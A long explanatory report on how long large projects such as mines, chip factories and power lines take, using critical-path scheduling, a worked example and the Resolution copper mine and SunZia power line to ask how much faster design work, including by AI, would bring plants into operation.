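# How Long Large Projects Take: Design, Approval, Procurement and Construction in Mines, Chip Factories and Power Plants

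## The phases of a large project and how their lengths combine

Mines, chip factories and power plants go through much the same sequence of phases: studies, approval, an investment decision, detailed design, procurement, construction, testing and an increase to full output. The quickest projects take about two years and the slowest several decades. Engineers, regulators, equipment makers and construction crews often work at the same time, so the length of the design work is a poor guide to how much sooner a plant would open if better software, more engineers or AI sped up the design. The time saved depends on which other work has to wait for the design, and for how long.

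### From first study to full output

*Front-end engineering* covers the studies and preliminary design that an owner pays for before deciding to build. It sets the scope, cost estimate and schedule. For a mine, it usually ends in a feasibility study, which assesses whether the ore is worth the cost of mining it. Cost estimates become more accurate only as the design develops. The National Academies' *Laying the Foundation for New and Advanced Nuclear Reactors* (2023) reproduces the scale that cost engineers use. When at most 2% of a project is defined, the actual cost may be anywhere from 50% below the estimate to 100% above it. Owners typically authorise a budget when 10 to 40% is defined, when the range is, at its widest, from 20% below the estimate to 30% above it.

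*Approval* is the phase in which public authorities decide whether the owner may build. The most extensive US federal review is the environmental impact statement, which agencies must complete before major federal approvals. An application must describe the plant's footprint, discharges and hazards. A preliminary design can often provide enough detail for this, so the owner can apply well before the drawings are complete.

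The *final investment decision* is when the owner commits the money to build. It has no duration, but it can delay any work the owner refuses to pay for until then.

*Detailed engineering* produces the drawings, calculations and specifications that buyers use to order parts and crews use to build. The end of this phase is hard to define. The National Academies define a "100 percent" design as one with every calculation and drawing ready to issue to the constructor, but the owner will probably have comments, so it is really closer to 90% complete. The US agency that builds nuclear weapons facilities does not let construction start on the nuclear parts until the design reaches that stage, but it lets crews start on ordinary offices and warehouses when the design is 35 to 50% complete. Deliberately starting construction before the design is finished is called fast-tracking.

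*Procurement* turns specifications into delivered equipment. Long-lead equipment, such as turbines or reactor vessels, takes years to arrive, so the owner has to order it long before anyone can install it.

*Site works* run from clearing the ground to installing the last machine. Construction of a nuclear plant is conventionally counted from first concrete, the first pour of safety-related concrete, though crews may already have spent many months on earthworks. During *commissioning*, which comes next, engineers test the finished plant system by system until it can operate. Further approval may be needed at this stage, because some licensing schemes require a second licence before a reactor can start up. *Ramp-up* is the increase from first output to full volume.

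### Where the clock starts

The Eagle Mine, a nickel and copper mine in northern Michigan, shows how much a project's reported duration depends on its starting point. Rio Tinto discovered the deposit in 2002 and carried out the feasibility study in 2007, according to the trade publication Mining Technology. Michigan had already received permit applications from Rio Tinto's subsidiary Kennecott in February 2006, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Kennecott Eagle Mine Project*. The state approved the permits in December 2007. Opponents contested them, and an administrative judge ruled for the state in August 2009, according to *Eagle Mine* by the Keweenaw Bay Indian Community, one of the opponents. The state gave its last authorisation for the mine itself on 14 January 2010, and Kennecott Eagle Minerals (2010) that day announced a three-year build, with production in 2013.

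Construction began that year, but production did not start on schedule. Michigan Public (2013) carried an Associated Press report that Rio Tinto had delayed production because of volatile commodity markets. The company then sold the half-built mine to Lundin Mining. Mining Weekly's *Lundin starts commercial production at US nickel/copper mine* gives the start-up date as 23 September 2014, with commercial production two months later. The mine therefore took 12 years from discovery, a little over eight and a half from application, or about four from the start of construction. Even the four-year figure includes a delay unrelated to engineering, permits or crews.

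Chip factories have the same problem, though the labels differ. The South Korean memory maker SK hynix announced its Yongin site in 2019 and then ran into trouble over land and water, according to Tsai and Ke. Preparation of the surrounding industrial complex was due to start in May 2022, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Yongin SK Semiconductor Complex to Begin Construction Next Month*. Work on the factory itself began on 24 February 2025, three days after the city approved it, according to the same newspaper's *SK Hynix Breaks Ground on Phase 1 Fab at Yongin Cluster*. SK hynix has since brought forward the opening of the first cleanroom, the dust-free hall where the tools stand, from May 2027 to February 2027. *골조 끝낸 SK하이닉스 용인 1기 팹, 내년 4분기 첫 양산…'트리니티팹'도 베일 벗었다* (이, 2026) put the first stage at over 85% complete in November 2026, with the first production wafers due in the fourth quarter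 of 2027.

| Clock starts at | Eagle Mine, to start-up in September 2014 | Yongin factory, to first wafers planned for late 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery or announcement | about 12 years (2002) | 8 to 9 years (2019) |
| Permit application, or planned site preparation | 8 years 7 months (February 2006) | about 5½ years (May 2022) |
| Start of construction | about 4 years (2010) | about 2¾ years (February 2025) |

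A project's reported length also depends on which milestone counts as the end. SK hynix could accurately report two years from groundbreaking to the first cleanroom, but installing tools in that cleanroom will take most of 2027, and the factory will eventually have six cleanrooms.

Even a duration measured from the permit can be ambiguous, because a site may have had more than one. Florence Copper in Arizona received its final federal permit decision from the EPA in September 2023. Mining Weekly (2026) dates the start of construction to January 2024 and the first copper to February 2026, less than two and a half years after that decision. But the Town of Florence records an earlier permit for the site, issued to a different company in 1997, nearly 29 years before the first copper.

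An average depends on these choices and also on which projects are sampled. Manalo (2026), in *From Discovery to Delay*, an S&P Global study of 232 mines, found an average of 16 years from discovery to production. The 203 mines already operating took 14 years on average. The other 29, which have feasibility studies but no output yet, average nearly 30 years, a figure based partly on estimated start dates. Manalo attributes the gap to permitting and says the 30 years is five times the lead time of the 1990s. That comparison overstates the change, though permitting surely contributes. All the operating mines in the sample were discovered in 1990 or later, so any that opened in the 1990s took at most ten years. The group of mines that have not yet opened is also bound to contain a high share of slow ones.

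### Critical path and float

Eagle also shows that phases can overlap, so their lengths do not add up to the length of a project. State review lasted almost four years. The EPA spent more than three years on the mine's wastewater system, nearly all of it while the state review was still open. Appeals and lawsuits ran from March 2010 into late 2013, while crews dug the mine. Those three periods and the four and a half years between the last state authorisation and start-up total about fifteen years, but they all fell within eight and a half years.

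The standard way to combine the lengths of a project's phases dates from the late 1950s. *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling* (Kelley and Walker, 1959) describes a method that grew out of work at the chemical company du Pont on scheduling engineering projects by computer. The planner lists every task, its duration and the tasks that must finish before it can start. Kelley and Walker also treat the delivery of materials and the authorisation of funds as tasks. The calculation then takes two passes.

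- Going forwards, each task starts as soon as the last of its predecessors has finished. This gives its earliest start, and the end of the final task gives the earliest possible finish for the project.
- Going backwards from that finish, each task must end before the first of its successors has to begin. This gives its latest finish.

The float of a task is the time it can slip without delaying the project. It equals the task's latest finish, minus its earliest start, minus its duration. Tasks with zero float form the critical path, the longest chain of dependent tasks, which sets the project's earliest possible finish.

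The scheduling guide of the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, illustrates this with the last jobs in a house. In GAO's *Best Practice 6*, crews lay the floors in six days, fit the kitchen cabinets in two and set the plumbing fixtures in three, so the job takes 11 days. The laundry cabinets take one day and can be fitted at the same time as the kitchen's, so they have one day of float, and fitting them faster would not shorten the job. A task is critical because of its place in the schedule, however important or difficult it is. GAO notes that even a mundane task such as staff training can be on the critical path and delay the finish. The critical path can also change when a critical task speeds up or another task uses up its float.

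### Calendar time, hours and cost

Duration is also different from effort. In an example from GAO's *Best Practice 4*, a job that two painters finish in two eight-hour days has a duration of two days but takes 32 hours of work. The finish date also depends on which days the crew works. A four-day task that begins on a Thursday ends on Sunday if the crew works weekends and on Tuesday if it does not.

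Adding people does not always shorten a task. GAO's *Resources, Effort, and Duration* notes that complex tasks may take longer with a bigger team, because its members have more to coordinate, and that some tasks have a fixed duration. A satellite spends the same number of days in a vacuum chamber however many engineers watch, though each extra engineer adds to the cost. Public consultation also takes a fixed time. More staff could not have shortened the 78-day comment period that preceded Michigan's air permit for Eagle.

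Kelley and Walker gave each task two durations, a "normal" one at which it costs least and a shorter "crash" one, which is the fastest it can go at any price. Spending more can shorten a task to its crash duration but no further. A tool that drafts faster shortens the crash duration for design, but not for a public hearing or a steel forging.

A project's spending is not spread evenly over its schedule either. The American chipmaker Micron unveiled a factory complex in New York State in 2022 and hoped to start building in mid-2024, but a 20,000-page environmental review helped push the groundbreaking to January 2026, as TrendForce (2026) reported. *Micron begins vertical construction at Clay fab ahead of schedule* (W.Media, 2026) reports that the company directed about $675 million to contractors and suppliers in the state during its first six months on site. Weighting each phase by its spending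 would therefore give the years before groundbreaking very little weight.

### A 54-month example

In a hypothetical plant project, design takes 12 months. After the first six, the owner can apply for approval, which takes 24 months, and order the main machine, which takes 36 months to be delivered. Site preparation takes 12 months and can start once approval is granted and the drawings are finished. Installation takes six months and requires both the prepared site and the machine. Commissioning then takes another six months.

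| Task | Months | Earliest start | Earliest finish | Float |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design, first half | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Design, second half | 6 | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Approval | 24 | 6 | 30 | 0 |
| Main machine, order to delivery | 36 | 6 | 42 | 0 |
| Site preparation | 12 | 30 | 42 | 0 |
| Installation | 6 | 42 | 48 | 0 |
| Commissioning | 6 | 48 | 54 | 0 |

The durations sum to 96 months, but the project takes 54. If engineers designed ten times faster, the design would take 1.2 months instead of 12, and the application and the order would go out after 0.6 months instead of six. Everything that depends on them would happen 5.4 months earlier, so the plant would open after 48.6 months, a saving of 10%. The second half of the design would also be 5.4 months shorter, but that would only add to its float, because the drawings would have had to wait for the permit anyway. The total saving is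 therefore about half the 20% that one might expect from design taking up 22% of the schedule.

Two chains lead from the end of the first design stage to installation: approval followed by site preparation, and the wait for the machine. Each takes 36 months, so both are critical. A delay on any one of several critical paths delays the whole project, according to eCampusOntario's construction textbook *Fundamental Scheduling Procedures*. But if the regulator halves its review to 12 months, the site is ready at month 30 and the crews wait a year for the machine, so the plant still opens at month 54. The plant opens a year earlier only if both chains are a year shorter.

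Parallel chains also make the plan fragile because both must finish on time. If each has a 50% chance of doing so, and the two are independent, the plant has a 25% chance of being finished within 54 months.

The example also assumes that the owner will risk ordering a machine two years before knowing whether the plant will get its permit. If the owner waited until approval at month 30 to make the final investment decision and place the order, the machine would arrive at month 66 and the plant would open at month 78. That 24-month delay is more than four times what the tenfold speed-up in design would save.

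### The design share

The *design share* is the fraction of elapsed time during which unfinished design work holds up the project. A month counts only if finishing the design sooner would have let a later step start sooner and brought the opening forward. In the example, the first six months count and the next six do not, so the design share is 6 out of 54, or 11%. Faster design could therefore bring the opening forward by at most six months. Speeding up design by a factor of *k* saves 6 × (1 − 1/*k*) months, so a twofold speed-up saves three months, a tenfold speed-up 5.4, and a hundredfold speed-up about 5.9.

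The design share varies by project, and modest changes can alter it considerably. If the second half of the design takes 30 months instead of six, the drawings are ready at month 36, site preparation starts six months late, and the plant opens at month 60. Design then holds the project up for 12 of the 60 months, a share of 20%. Months 6 to 30 still do not count, because the permit was missing as well. If design instead goes to plan but the regulator wants a full year of groundwater readings with the application, the readings start on the first day and finish at month 12, and the plant again opens at month 60. The design share is then zero, although the engineers are as busy as before.

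The definition holds every other duration fixed, so it captures the effect of faster design but not of better design. Better design can prevent rework, which is work done again because the design changed or the first attempt was faulty, and it can sometimes remove the need for an approval. At Eagle, Kennecott redesigned the wastewater system, and the EPA decided in July 2010 that the new version did not need the federal permit that had been under review for more than three years. Even there, an earlier redesign would probably have saved little calendar time, because the federal review ended less than six months after the state's last order for the mine.

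## A copper mine: Resolution in Arizona

Resolution is a planned underground copper mine about 60 miles east of Phoenix. Geologists discovered the deposit in 1995. Its owners, Rio Tinto (55%) and BHP (45%), aim to open the mine by the mid-2030s, about 40 years after the discovery, but have not yet made the final investment decision. According to *Project Overview*, published by Resolution Copper, the joint venture that runs the project, the ore lies 5,000 to 7,000 feet underground and averages about 1.5% copper. The mine could produce up to 40 billion pounds of copper over 40 years and supply as much as a quarter of US demand.

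Between 2013 and 2026 the project's progress depended mainly on federal approval and the courts. Before that it depended largely on underground work, as it does again now.

### Drilling, shafts and studies, 1995–2013

A discovery hole proves only that there is ore at one spot. To learn how much there is, geologists drill more holes and bring up cylinders of rock called core. Laboratories measure the metal in each length of core, and geologists estimate what lies between the holes. Rio Tinto reports its estimates under the JORC Code, an Australasian standard with three levels of confidence, rising from inferred to indicated to measured. Moving up a level generally takes more closely spaced holes. Only ore estimated at the indicated level or higher can count as a reserve, meaning ore the company can mine at a profit.

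Metallurgists also process samples of the core to find out how much copper a plant would recover, and engineers test the rock's strength to predict how it will break. Engineers use the results in a series of increasingly detailed front-end engineering studies. In a scoping study, they check whether a mine is plausible. In a prefeasibility study, they compare ways of building it, and in the feasibility study, they work out the chosen option in detail.

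Resolution's engineers chose panel caving, in which crews dig tunnels beneath the ore and let it collapse into them. The surface would eventually collapse as well. The U.S. Forest Service's *Record of Decision* (2026) forecasts a crater 800 to 1,115 feet deep and about 1.8 miles across. The crater would destroy Oak Flat, a site sacred to the San Carlos Apache Tribe, and much of the later dispute arose from that.

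The depth of the ore also made it hard to reach. The Magma Copper Company had built a shaft nearby, No. 9, in 1971, but it was only 4,800 feet deep. Resolution's owners sank a new one, No. 10, to 6,943 feet, according to Resolution Copper (2025). In *Additional Resolution mine investment approved*, Rio Tinto counts spending from 2004, nine years after the discovery, so the heavy work probably started late. The total has since passed $2 billion and covers the new shaft, repairs to the old one, drilling, ore tests and the permit process.

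In November 2013, 18 years after the discovery, the company filed its mine plan with the Forest Service, which managed the land above the deposit. The engineering studies were still far from finished. In late 2017 Rio Tinto approved another $368 million, partly for mine planning within the prefeasibility study, according to *Rio commits more funds to US copper*. In January 2021 Rio Tinto still expected the feasibility study to take several years, according to its *Resolution Copper project enters next phase of public consultation*.

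Some of those 18 years count as design, because engineers had to lay out the mine before the plan could describe it. Drilling and shaft sinking probably account for more of them, since engineers had to sample the ore before they could lay out a cave under it.

### Twelve years of approval, 2013–2026

| Period | Length | What the project was waiting for |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 to November 2013 | about 18 years | Drilling, shafts and studies for the mine plan |
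| November 2013 to December 2014 | 13 months | The Forest Service's finding that the plan was complete |
| December 2014 to March 2016 | 15 months | The start of the environmental review |
| March 2016 to January 2021 | 4 years 10 months | The environmental impact statement |
| January 2021 to June 2025 | 4 years 5 months | A new statement, after the government withdrew the first |
| June 2025 to March 2026 | 9 months | The courts |
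| March 2026 to about 2029 (planned) | about 3 years | More drilling, the feasibility study and state permits |
| About 2029 to the mid-2030s (planned) | about 6 years | Construction up to first ore |

In December 2014, Congress ordered the Forest Service to hand over about 2,400 acres around the deposit in exchange for more than 5,400 acres elsewhere, but only after the agency had completed a single environmental impact statement covering the whole mine. The transfer then had to take place within 60 days of the statement's publication, so the company's plans for that land depended on the statement.

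The review opened on 18 March 2016 and the draft statement came out on 9 August 2019, according to the U.S. Forest Service's *Resolution Copper Project and Land Exchange*. The final version followed in January 2021. Some steps were quick. In September 2020, for example, the Forest Service took three weeks to screen and accept the company's application for pipeline routes.

On 1 March 2021, six weeks after a change of administration, the Department of Agriculture told the Forest Service to withdraw the environmental impact statement. The department wanted to check that the analysis complied with the law and to understand the tribes' concerns. The Forest Service published a new version more than four years later, on 20 June 2025. By then the project faced three lawsuits, brought by the San Carlos Apache Tribe, the group Apache Stronghold and the Arizona Mining Reform Coalition, according to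 the U.S. Forest Service's *Project Notice*.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, then halted the exchange while it considered the case. On 13 March 2026 the court ruled that the opponents were unlikely to win and refused to block the exchange, according to Bloomberg Law's *Arizona Groups’ Dismissed Challenge of Mine Land Transfer Upheld* (2026). Three days later the Forest Service completed the exchange and issued its final decision, but legal risk remains. According to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Appeals Court Declines to Reconsider Oak Flat Land Transfer* (2026), a statement by one of the opponents, the Ninth Circuit refused a rehearing in September over the dissent of five judges, but the underlying case about the quality of the review continues in the district court.

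Engineers changed the design considerably during the review. They moved parts of the processing plant off federal land and chose a site on private and state land for the tailings, the waste rock left after processing. Together with the land exchange, these changes left most of the mine outside the Forest Service's authority, and the agency's 2026 decision covers only power lines, pipelines and roads. A redesign at Eagle had removed the need for a federal permit, but Resolution still needed the review because Congress had required a statement on the entire mine before the land changed hands.

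The delay also created more work for the Forest Service, which adopted a new management plan for the Tonto National Forest in December 2023. The project did not comply with the plan, so the agency had to amend nine guidelines and seven of the plan's stated goals for this one mine.

The company used part of the wait to extend the No. 9 shaft to 6,898 feet and connect it to No. 10, which took several years and cost $200 million. It finished in November 2025, four months before the exchange. The shaft work could have run somewhat late without delaying the project, but some of the drilling could not. The company could not drill about 30% of the deposit until it owned the land, according to Scheyder (2026), in *Rio Tinto expects Resolution Copper mine to open by mid-2030s*, and engineers could not finish the feasibility study without those holes.

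### What remains before the first copper

Arizona has yet to issue permits for water, air and tailings, and the company must still acquire the tailings site. The local utility needs a state certificate for its power lines. The US Army Corps of Engineers must also make a decision about the effects of the tailings site and its pipeline on streams and other waters.

The company has begun a two-year programme of about $500 million on site, as Rio Tinto's *Resolution Copper completes historic land exchange* announced in March 2026. In August it signed drilling contracts that run for two and a half years, into early 2029 (Resolution Copper, 2026). Crews will drill from the surface and from about 6,800 feet underground. In November Rio Tinto approved a further $144 million, partly for feasibility studies and the final design of equipment that will move rock in the shafts, according to Smith (2026)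 in *Rio Tinto approves $144 million investment to advance Resolution Copper project*. The studies therefore overlap with the drilling, but the last drilling results will arrive near the end.

The mid-2030s target leaves little room for delay. In 2021 Rio Tinto expected to build for about ten years after the investment decision before it could start mining. If the decision comes in 2029, when the drilling contracts end, mining would start in about 2039. The plan in the Forest Service's decision is faster because production begins in year 6 of a nine-year construction period. If year 1 is 2029, production would begin in 2034. The target is therefore plausible only if the company starts mining well before it finishes building, or makes its decision before it has all the drilling results. A lost lawsuit or a slow state permit would push the date back further.

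### How Resolution compares with other mines

Manalo (2023) found that 127 mines that opened between 2002 and 2023 took an average of 15.7 years to go from discovery to production, with a range of six to 32 years. *Mine development times* (Bonakdarpour, Hoffman and Rajan, 2024), another S&P Global study, splits the same figures into three phases.

| Years | Discovery, exploration and studies | To a construction decision | Building | Total |
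|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 127 mines | 11.9 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 15.7 |
| Copper (34) | 12.4 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 16.2 |
| Gold (70) | 11.9 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 15.2 |
| Nickel (13) | 11.0 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 17.5 |

Resolution has already taken 31 years, almost twice the copper average, and by the time it opens it will have taken longer than the slowest mine in the sample. The company needed 18 years to file a plan, while copper mines take an average of 12.4 years to complete exploration and studies. The mine's depth also makes construction far longer than the usual 2.4 years.

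These averages leave out deposits that never became mines and those still waiting, like Resolution, which shortens the averages. Manalo also left out mines without enough dates and satellite mines, which use an older mine's infrastructure. Satellite mines are probably quicker to develop, so omitting them probably lengthens the averages.

The most widely quoted US figure has the opposite problem. Bonakdarpour and colleagues found that a US mine takes almost 29 years on average, longer than anywhere except Zambia. Only three of the 13 US mines in their sample had opened: Eagle, Ruby Hill and Pogo. Those three took 13 years on average, so the other ten must average about 34, and counting them more than doubled the US figure. If an unopened mine had no projected start date, the researchers assumed 2030. That is too early for Resolution, which will miss 2030 by years, but it also gave an opening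 date to projects that may never open. The National Mining Association, the US industry's lobby group, supported the study and agreed its scope. S&P says that the association supplied no data and that the conclusions are S&P's own, but the higher average helps the association argue for faster permits.

S&P's later estimates are lower. *From 6 years to 18 years* (Manalo, 2025) puts the US average at 19.1 years and the global average at 15.5. Its sample included 20 unopened mines, all of which had at least reached the feasibility stage. S&P's estimate of the US average thus went from 13 years to 29 and then to 19 in successive years, mostly because S&P changed which mines it counted.

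The title of the 2025 study refers to a rise from about six years for mines that opened in the 1990s to 17.8 years for those that opened between 2020 and 2024. Part of that rise comes from the study's cut-off on discovery dates, which excludes mines discovered earlier and so keeps slow mines out of the 1990s group. The cut-off in S&P's 2026 study of 232 mines has the same effect.

A simple model shows how strong this effect is. Suppose mines always take between 5 and 25 years, with every length equally likely, so the true average is always 15. Suppose also that companies discover deposits at a steady rate and that the sample includes only those discovered since 1990. Mines that open before 2000 will average 6.7 years, and those that open after 2015 will average 15. The starting date alone produces a rise of more than eight years, compared with the roughly twelve that S&P observed. The 2025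 study included a few mines discovered in the late 1980s, which would weaken the effect slightly. The real average may well have risen, but probably by much less than the title suggests.

S&P removed the Loma Larga gold project in Ecuador from its 2026 list after the government revoked its environmental licence, Manalo notes. An unopened mine can therefore count towards the average for years and then be dropped from it when the project fails.

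### What fills the first twelve years

The first phase, labelled "discovery, exploration, studies", takes 11.9 years, three quarters of the average. S&P does not split it further, but it evidently includes some permitting, because Canada's mines take 26 months longer than average to get from discovery to the end of their feasibility studies, and Manalo blames permits for the delay. The rest consists of drilling, laboratory tests, engineering studies and waiting for money or better prices.

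*Drilling* can go only as fast as rigs and access allow. Resolution's current programme uses four large surface rigs, and two of them were still in the factory in August 2026. Better analysis can reduce the number of holes needed by showing where the next one will teach geologists most. If this eliminated a quarter of the drilling, and the programme shortened in proportion, Resolution's two and a half years would fall by more than seven months.

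*Laboratory tests* take less time than drilling and can mostly run alongside it. They become critical at the end, when engineers are waiting for results from the last core. Software can predict some of those results from earlier samples, but a company about to spend billions of dollars will want to test the predictions on real rock.

*Engineering studies* are the part that is almost entirely thinking. Engineers estimate the size and shape of the ore body, compare mining methods, size the plant and work out the costs. AI could probably speed up much of this modelling, drafting and checking. But the studies delay a project only once the data are in, or when the owner is waiting for a study before paying for more drilling.

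Waiting can take longer than all the technical work on a mine. The Celestial nickel mine in the Philippines took 29 years, including 12 between the end of its feasibility studies and the start of production. Manalo attributes the delay to changes of owner and difficulty raising money. The Goro mine in New Caledonia took 28 years, with similar problems and local protests. Low nickel prices in the years after many of these deposits were found may have made it harder to raise money. Faster studies would have brought forward the start of the wait. Cheaper mine designs might have helped more, if they had made the mines profitable at the prices of the time.

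Using AI to find new deposits would not change any of these averages, because S&P measures lead time from discovery. A program that had found Resolution in 1985 instead of 1995 would have brought copper production forward by up to ten years, but S&P would have recorded the same lead time, because the ore would still have been more than a mile underground and beneath Oak Flat.

If Resolution's engineers need two years after the last drilling results to finish the studies and design work that construction depends on, doing that work instantly would save roughly 5% of the project's 40 or so years. The years before 2013 are harder to judge, but each one in which only engineering work was holding up the mine plan would add another 2.5 percentage points to the saving.

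## A power line: SunZia and the length of environmental review

SunZia is a wind farm and a 550-mile power line that carries its electricity from central New Mexico to southern Arizona. The farm has more than 900 turbines across an area of desert about the size of Chicago (Herschander, 2026, *How the biggest renewable energy project in US history finally got built*). The project cost $11 billion and can supply about a million homes, and two-thirds of the power goes to California (Groom, 2026, *Biggest Ever US Clean Energy Project is Complete After Nearly Two Decades*). Its developers applied for federal permission in June 2008 and hoped to open a first phase by 2013. They received their last major federal approval in 2023, and the whole project was operating in June 2026. Approval therefore took about 15 years, and construction took less than three.

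Resolution has spent most of its 12 years in the approval stage on a single environmental impact statement. SunZia needed two, and nearly six years passed between the first approval and the application that led to the second.

### Eighteen years from application to operation

| Period | Length | What the project was waiting for |
|---|---|---|
| June 2008 to May 2012 | 3 years 11 months | The draft of the first environmental impact statement |
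| May 2012 to June 2013 | 13 months | Public comment and the final statement |
| June 2013 to January 2015 | 19 months | A settlement with the Department of Defense, then the federal decision |
| January 2015 to December 2020 | 5 years 11 months | State permits, a wind farm to connect to and a new route |
| December 2020 to May 2023 | 2 years 5 months | The second federal review |
| May to September 2023 | 4 months | The amended right-of-way and the start of work |
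| September 2023 to June 2026 | 2 years 9 months | Construction and testing |

The total is longer if counted from 2006, when the first developer, SouthWestern Power Group, began planning. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2025) gives 17 years for developing and permitting the route and six for design and construction. These add up to 23 years, but the project took 20, so designers must have started about three years before the approvals were complete.

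The Bureau of Land Management (BLM), which manages much of the federal land in the West, led both reviews. The hardest choice in the first was how to get past Tucson. One route needed the consent of the Tohono O'odham Nation, which refused. Another ran close to poor, largely Latino neighbourhoods. The BLM chose a third, through the San Pedro Valley, which has many Native American sites.

The next obstacle was the White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, according to *U.S. Senator Martin Heinrich's Work to Deliver on the Promise*, a timeline by the senator's office. In May 2011 the Department of Defense accepted the BLM's preferred route on condition that part of it move north. That year the White House also picked SunZia as one of seven power lines for faster federal review. In 2012, after the draft statement came out, the department withdrew its support because it feared that the line would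 interfere with missile tests. A laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology spent about six months on a classified study, and in May 2014 the two agencies agreed that the developers would bury five miles of the line. Formal approval came in January 2015.

The owners signed a 50-year right-of-way agreement with the BLM in September 2016, according to SunZia Transmission's *SunZia Southwest Transmission Project Annual Progress Report* (2026). They also needed a state permit, but in 2018 New Mexico's utility commission dismissed their application because it gave too little detail about the line's route. This is one of the few points where unfinished design clearly delayed SunZia.

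Drawing a new route took more than two years, mainly because the owners had to negotiate it. Conservationists objected to the planned Rio Grande crossing because sandhill cranes gather there in winter. Pattern Energy, which planned the wind farm and bought the line in 2021, paid for research on where the cranes fly. It then moved the crossing next to existing power lines inside a wildlife refuge. The new route also avoided the missile range, so the five miles could stay above ground. Conservation groups that had opposed the project came to accept it.

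The new route needed a new federal review. The Federal Permitting Dashboard, a government website that tracks large projects, lists the application date as 21 December 2020. The draft environmental statement came out in April 2022 and the final one on 17 February 2023, and the BLM's New Mexico director signed the approval on 16 May (Bureau of Land Management, 2023).

By then Pattern had also replaced the planned pair of alternating-current lines with one direct-current line, which required a new study of how much power the grid could safely take from it. That study started in autumn 2022. The Western Electricity Coordinating Council, which oversees the reliability of the western grid, accepted the result on 22 May 2023, six days after the BLM's approval. A quicker federal review probably wouldn't have saved time unless Pattern had also started the grid study sooner.

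Work began in September 2023. In November the BLM paused it to hold more talks with tribes. In January 2024 the Tohono O'odham Nation, the San Carlos Apache Tribe and two conservation groups sued, arguing that the agency had not properly studied the cultural value of the San Pedro Valley. A district court dismissed the case, and the Ninth Circuit revived it in May 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *SunZia Transmission Case Survives Timing Issue on Appeal* (2025). By then crews had finished building in the valley (Copper Courier, 2025), so the lawsuit delayed the project little.

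### The steps of an environmental impact statement

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970, makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of a decision before they take it. It does not oblige them to choose the least harmful option. Agencies handle about 99% of their reviews with shorter documents, according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025), a survey by the White House office that oversees the system. At the Department of Transportation, for example, the middle tier of review, called an environmental assessment, took 9.6 months on average. The full statement has these steps:

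| Step | What happens | What mainly sets its length |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The agency publishes a notice of intent and asks which effects and alternatives it should study | Public meetings and a comment period |
| Field surveys | Biologists, archaeologists and hydrologists record what lies along each route | Seasons and access to land |
| Draft statement | Specialists predict the effects of each alternative and write them up | Analysis and writing |
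| Public comment | Anyone can criticise the draft | A fixed wait, usually 45 days or more |
| Final statement | The agency answers the comments and revises the document | Analysis and writing, plus negotiation with other agencies |
| Decision | An official signs a record of decision | A fixed wait of at least 30 days, plus negotiation |
| Litigation | Opponents ask a court to overturn the decision | Courts |

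Surveys can take a long time even when there is little to survey. Sandhill cranes are in central New Mexico only in winter, so a team that misses one winter has to wait for the next. Owners can avoid some of this delay by starting surveys before they apply, if they are willing to pay for data on a route that may change.

The average environmental impact statement has more than 1,000 pages, according to the Center for Growth and Opportunity, a research centre in Utah. The R Street Institute (2021), a free-market think tank, gives a median of 312 pages for 2019, down from a peak of 490 in 2016. A few very long documents would pull the average above the median, and the two counts may also treat appendices differently.

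The fixed waiting periods are short by comparison. In SunZia's second review, the public had 90 days to comment on the draft, but the final statement came ten months after the draft. The rules have required at least 30 days between the final statement and the decision, but the median gap is 2.8 months and the average is 5.3. The Council on Environmental Quality attributes the extra time to causes outside its own rules.

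### How long the statements take

The council's survey covers 1,903 statements that agencies finished between 2010 and 2024. It measures from the notice of intent to the final statement.

| Statements finished in | 2013–2016 | 2017–2020 | 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median length, in years | 3.5 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| Share that took two years or less | 21% | 27% | 39% |

The median was 2.2 years in 2024, down from 3.6 in 2019. Over the whole period agencies finished 542 statements, or 28%, within two years, but 15 took between 13 and 14 years. These very slow reviews pull the average well above the median. Measured to the decision, the median for 2021 to 2024 was 2.5 years and the average 3.8. An earlier edition, by the Council on Environmental Quality (2018), gave a median of 3.6 years and an average of 4.5 for 2010 to 2017. Both sides of the permitting debate can therefore cite an official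 figure that supports their case.

The improvement is probably real, but the figures have weaknesses. They leave out reviews that agencies withdrew and supplements to earlier statements, and they count pauses as working time. Because timing starts at the notice of intent, an agency can also shorten its recorded time by doing more of the work before it publishes the notice. The survey groups statements by the year they finished, which hides slow reviews that are still open, much as S&P's averages hide slow mines. The council suggests survival analysis, a statistical method that takes unfinished cases into account.

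SunZia's first environmental impact statement took about four years from the start of the process in 2009. The second took 26 months from application to final statement, the same as the 2024 median. It took less time by the council's method, which counts from the notice of intent, because the notice came after the application. Neither review was unusually long. The project took so long because it went through the process twice and because of what happened in between.

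Lawsuits add to these times in a minority of cases. Among 355 large transport and energy projects that completed federal reviews between 2010 and 2018, opponents sued before construction over 28% of those that needed a full statement. The rate was nearly two-thirds for solar farms, 50% for pipelines, 38% for wind farms and 31% for power lines. The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours faster permitting, examined appeals that federal courts decided between 2013 and 2022 and found that the average case ended 4.2 years after the agency published its review. Agencies won about 80% of the cases. The delay to a project can be shorter than 4.2 years, because owners often build while the case goes on, as SunZia's did.

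Faster reviews may attract more lawsuits. The R Street Institute notes that the Forest Service, which finishes its reviews quickly, was 1.4 times as likely as other agencies to face a suit. This is only a correlation, and the Forest Service also approves logging, which people would probably challenge no matter how long the review took.

Europe is not obviously faster with power lines. The closest equivalent to SunZia is SuedLink, a German direct-current line of about 430 miles. The German parliament declared it necessary in 2013, and the grid operators first planned to open it in 2022. In 2015, after local protests, parliament gave underground cables priority over pylons, so the operators had to plan the route again. Construction began in 2023 and should finish at the end of 2028. SuedLink took about ten years to reach construction, compared with SunZia's 15, but will probably take about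 twice as long to build. It had priority status under European Union rules, which limit permitting for such projects to 42 months.

### What changed between 2023 and 2026

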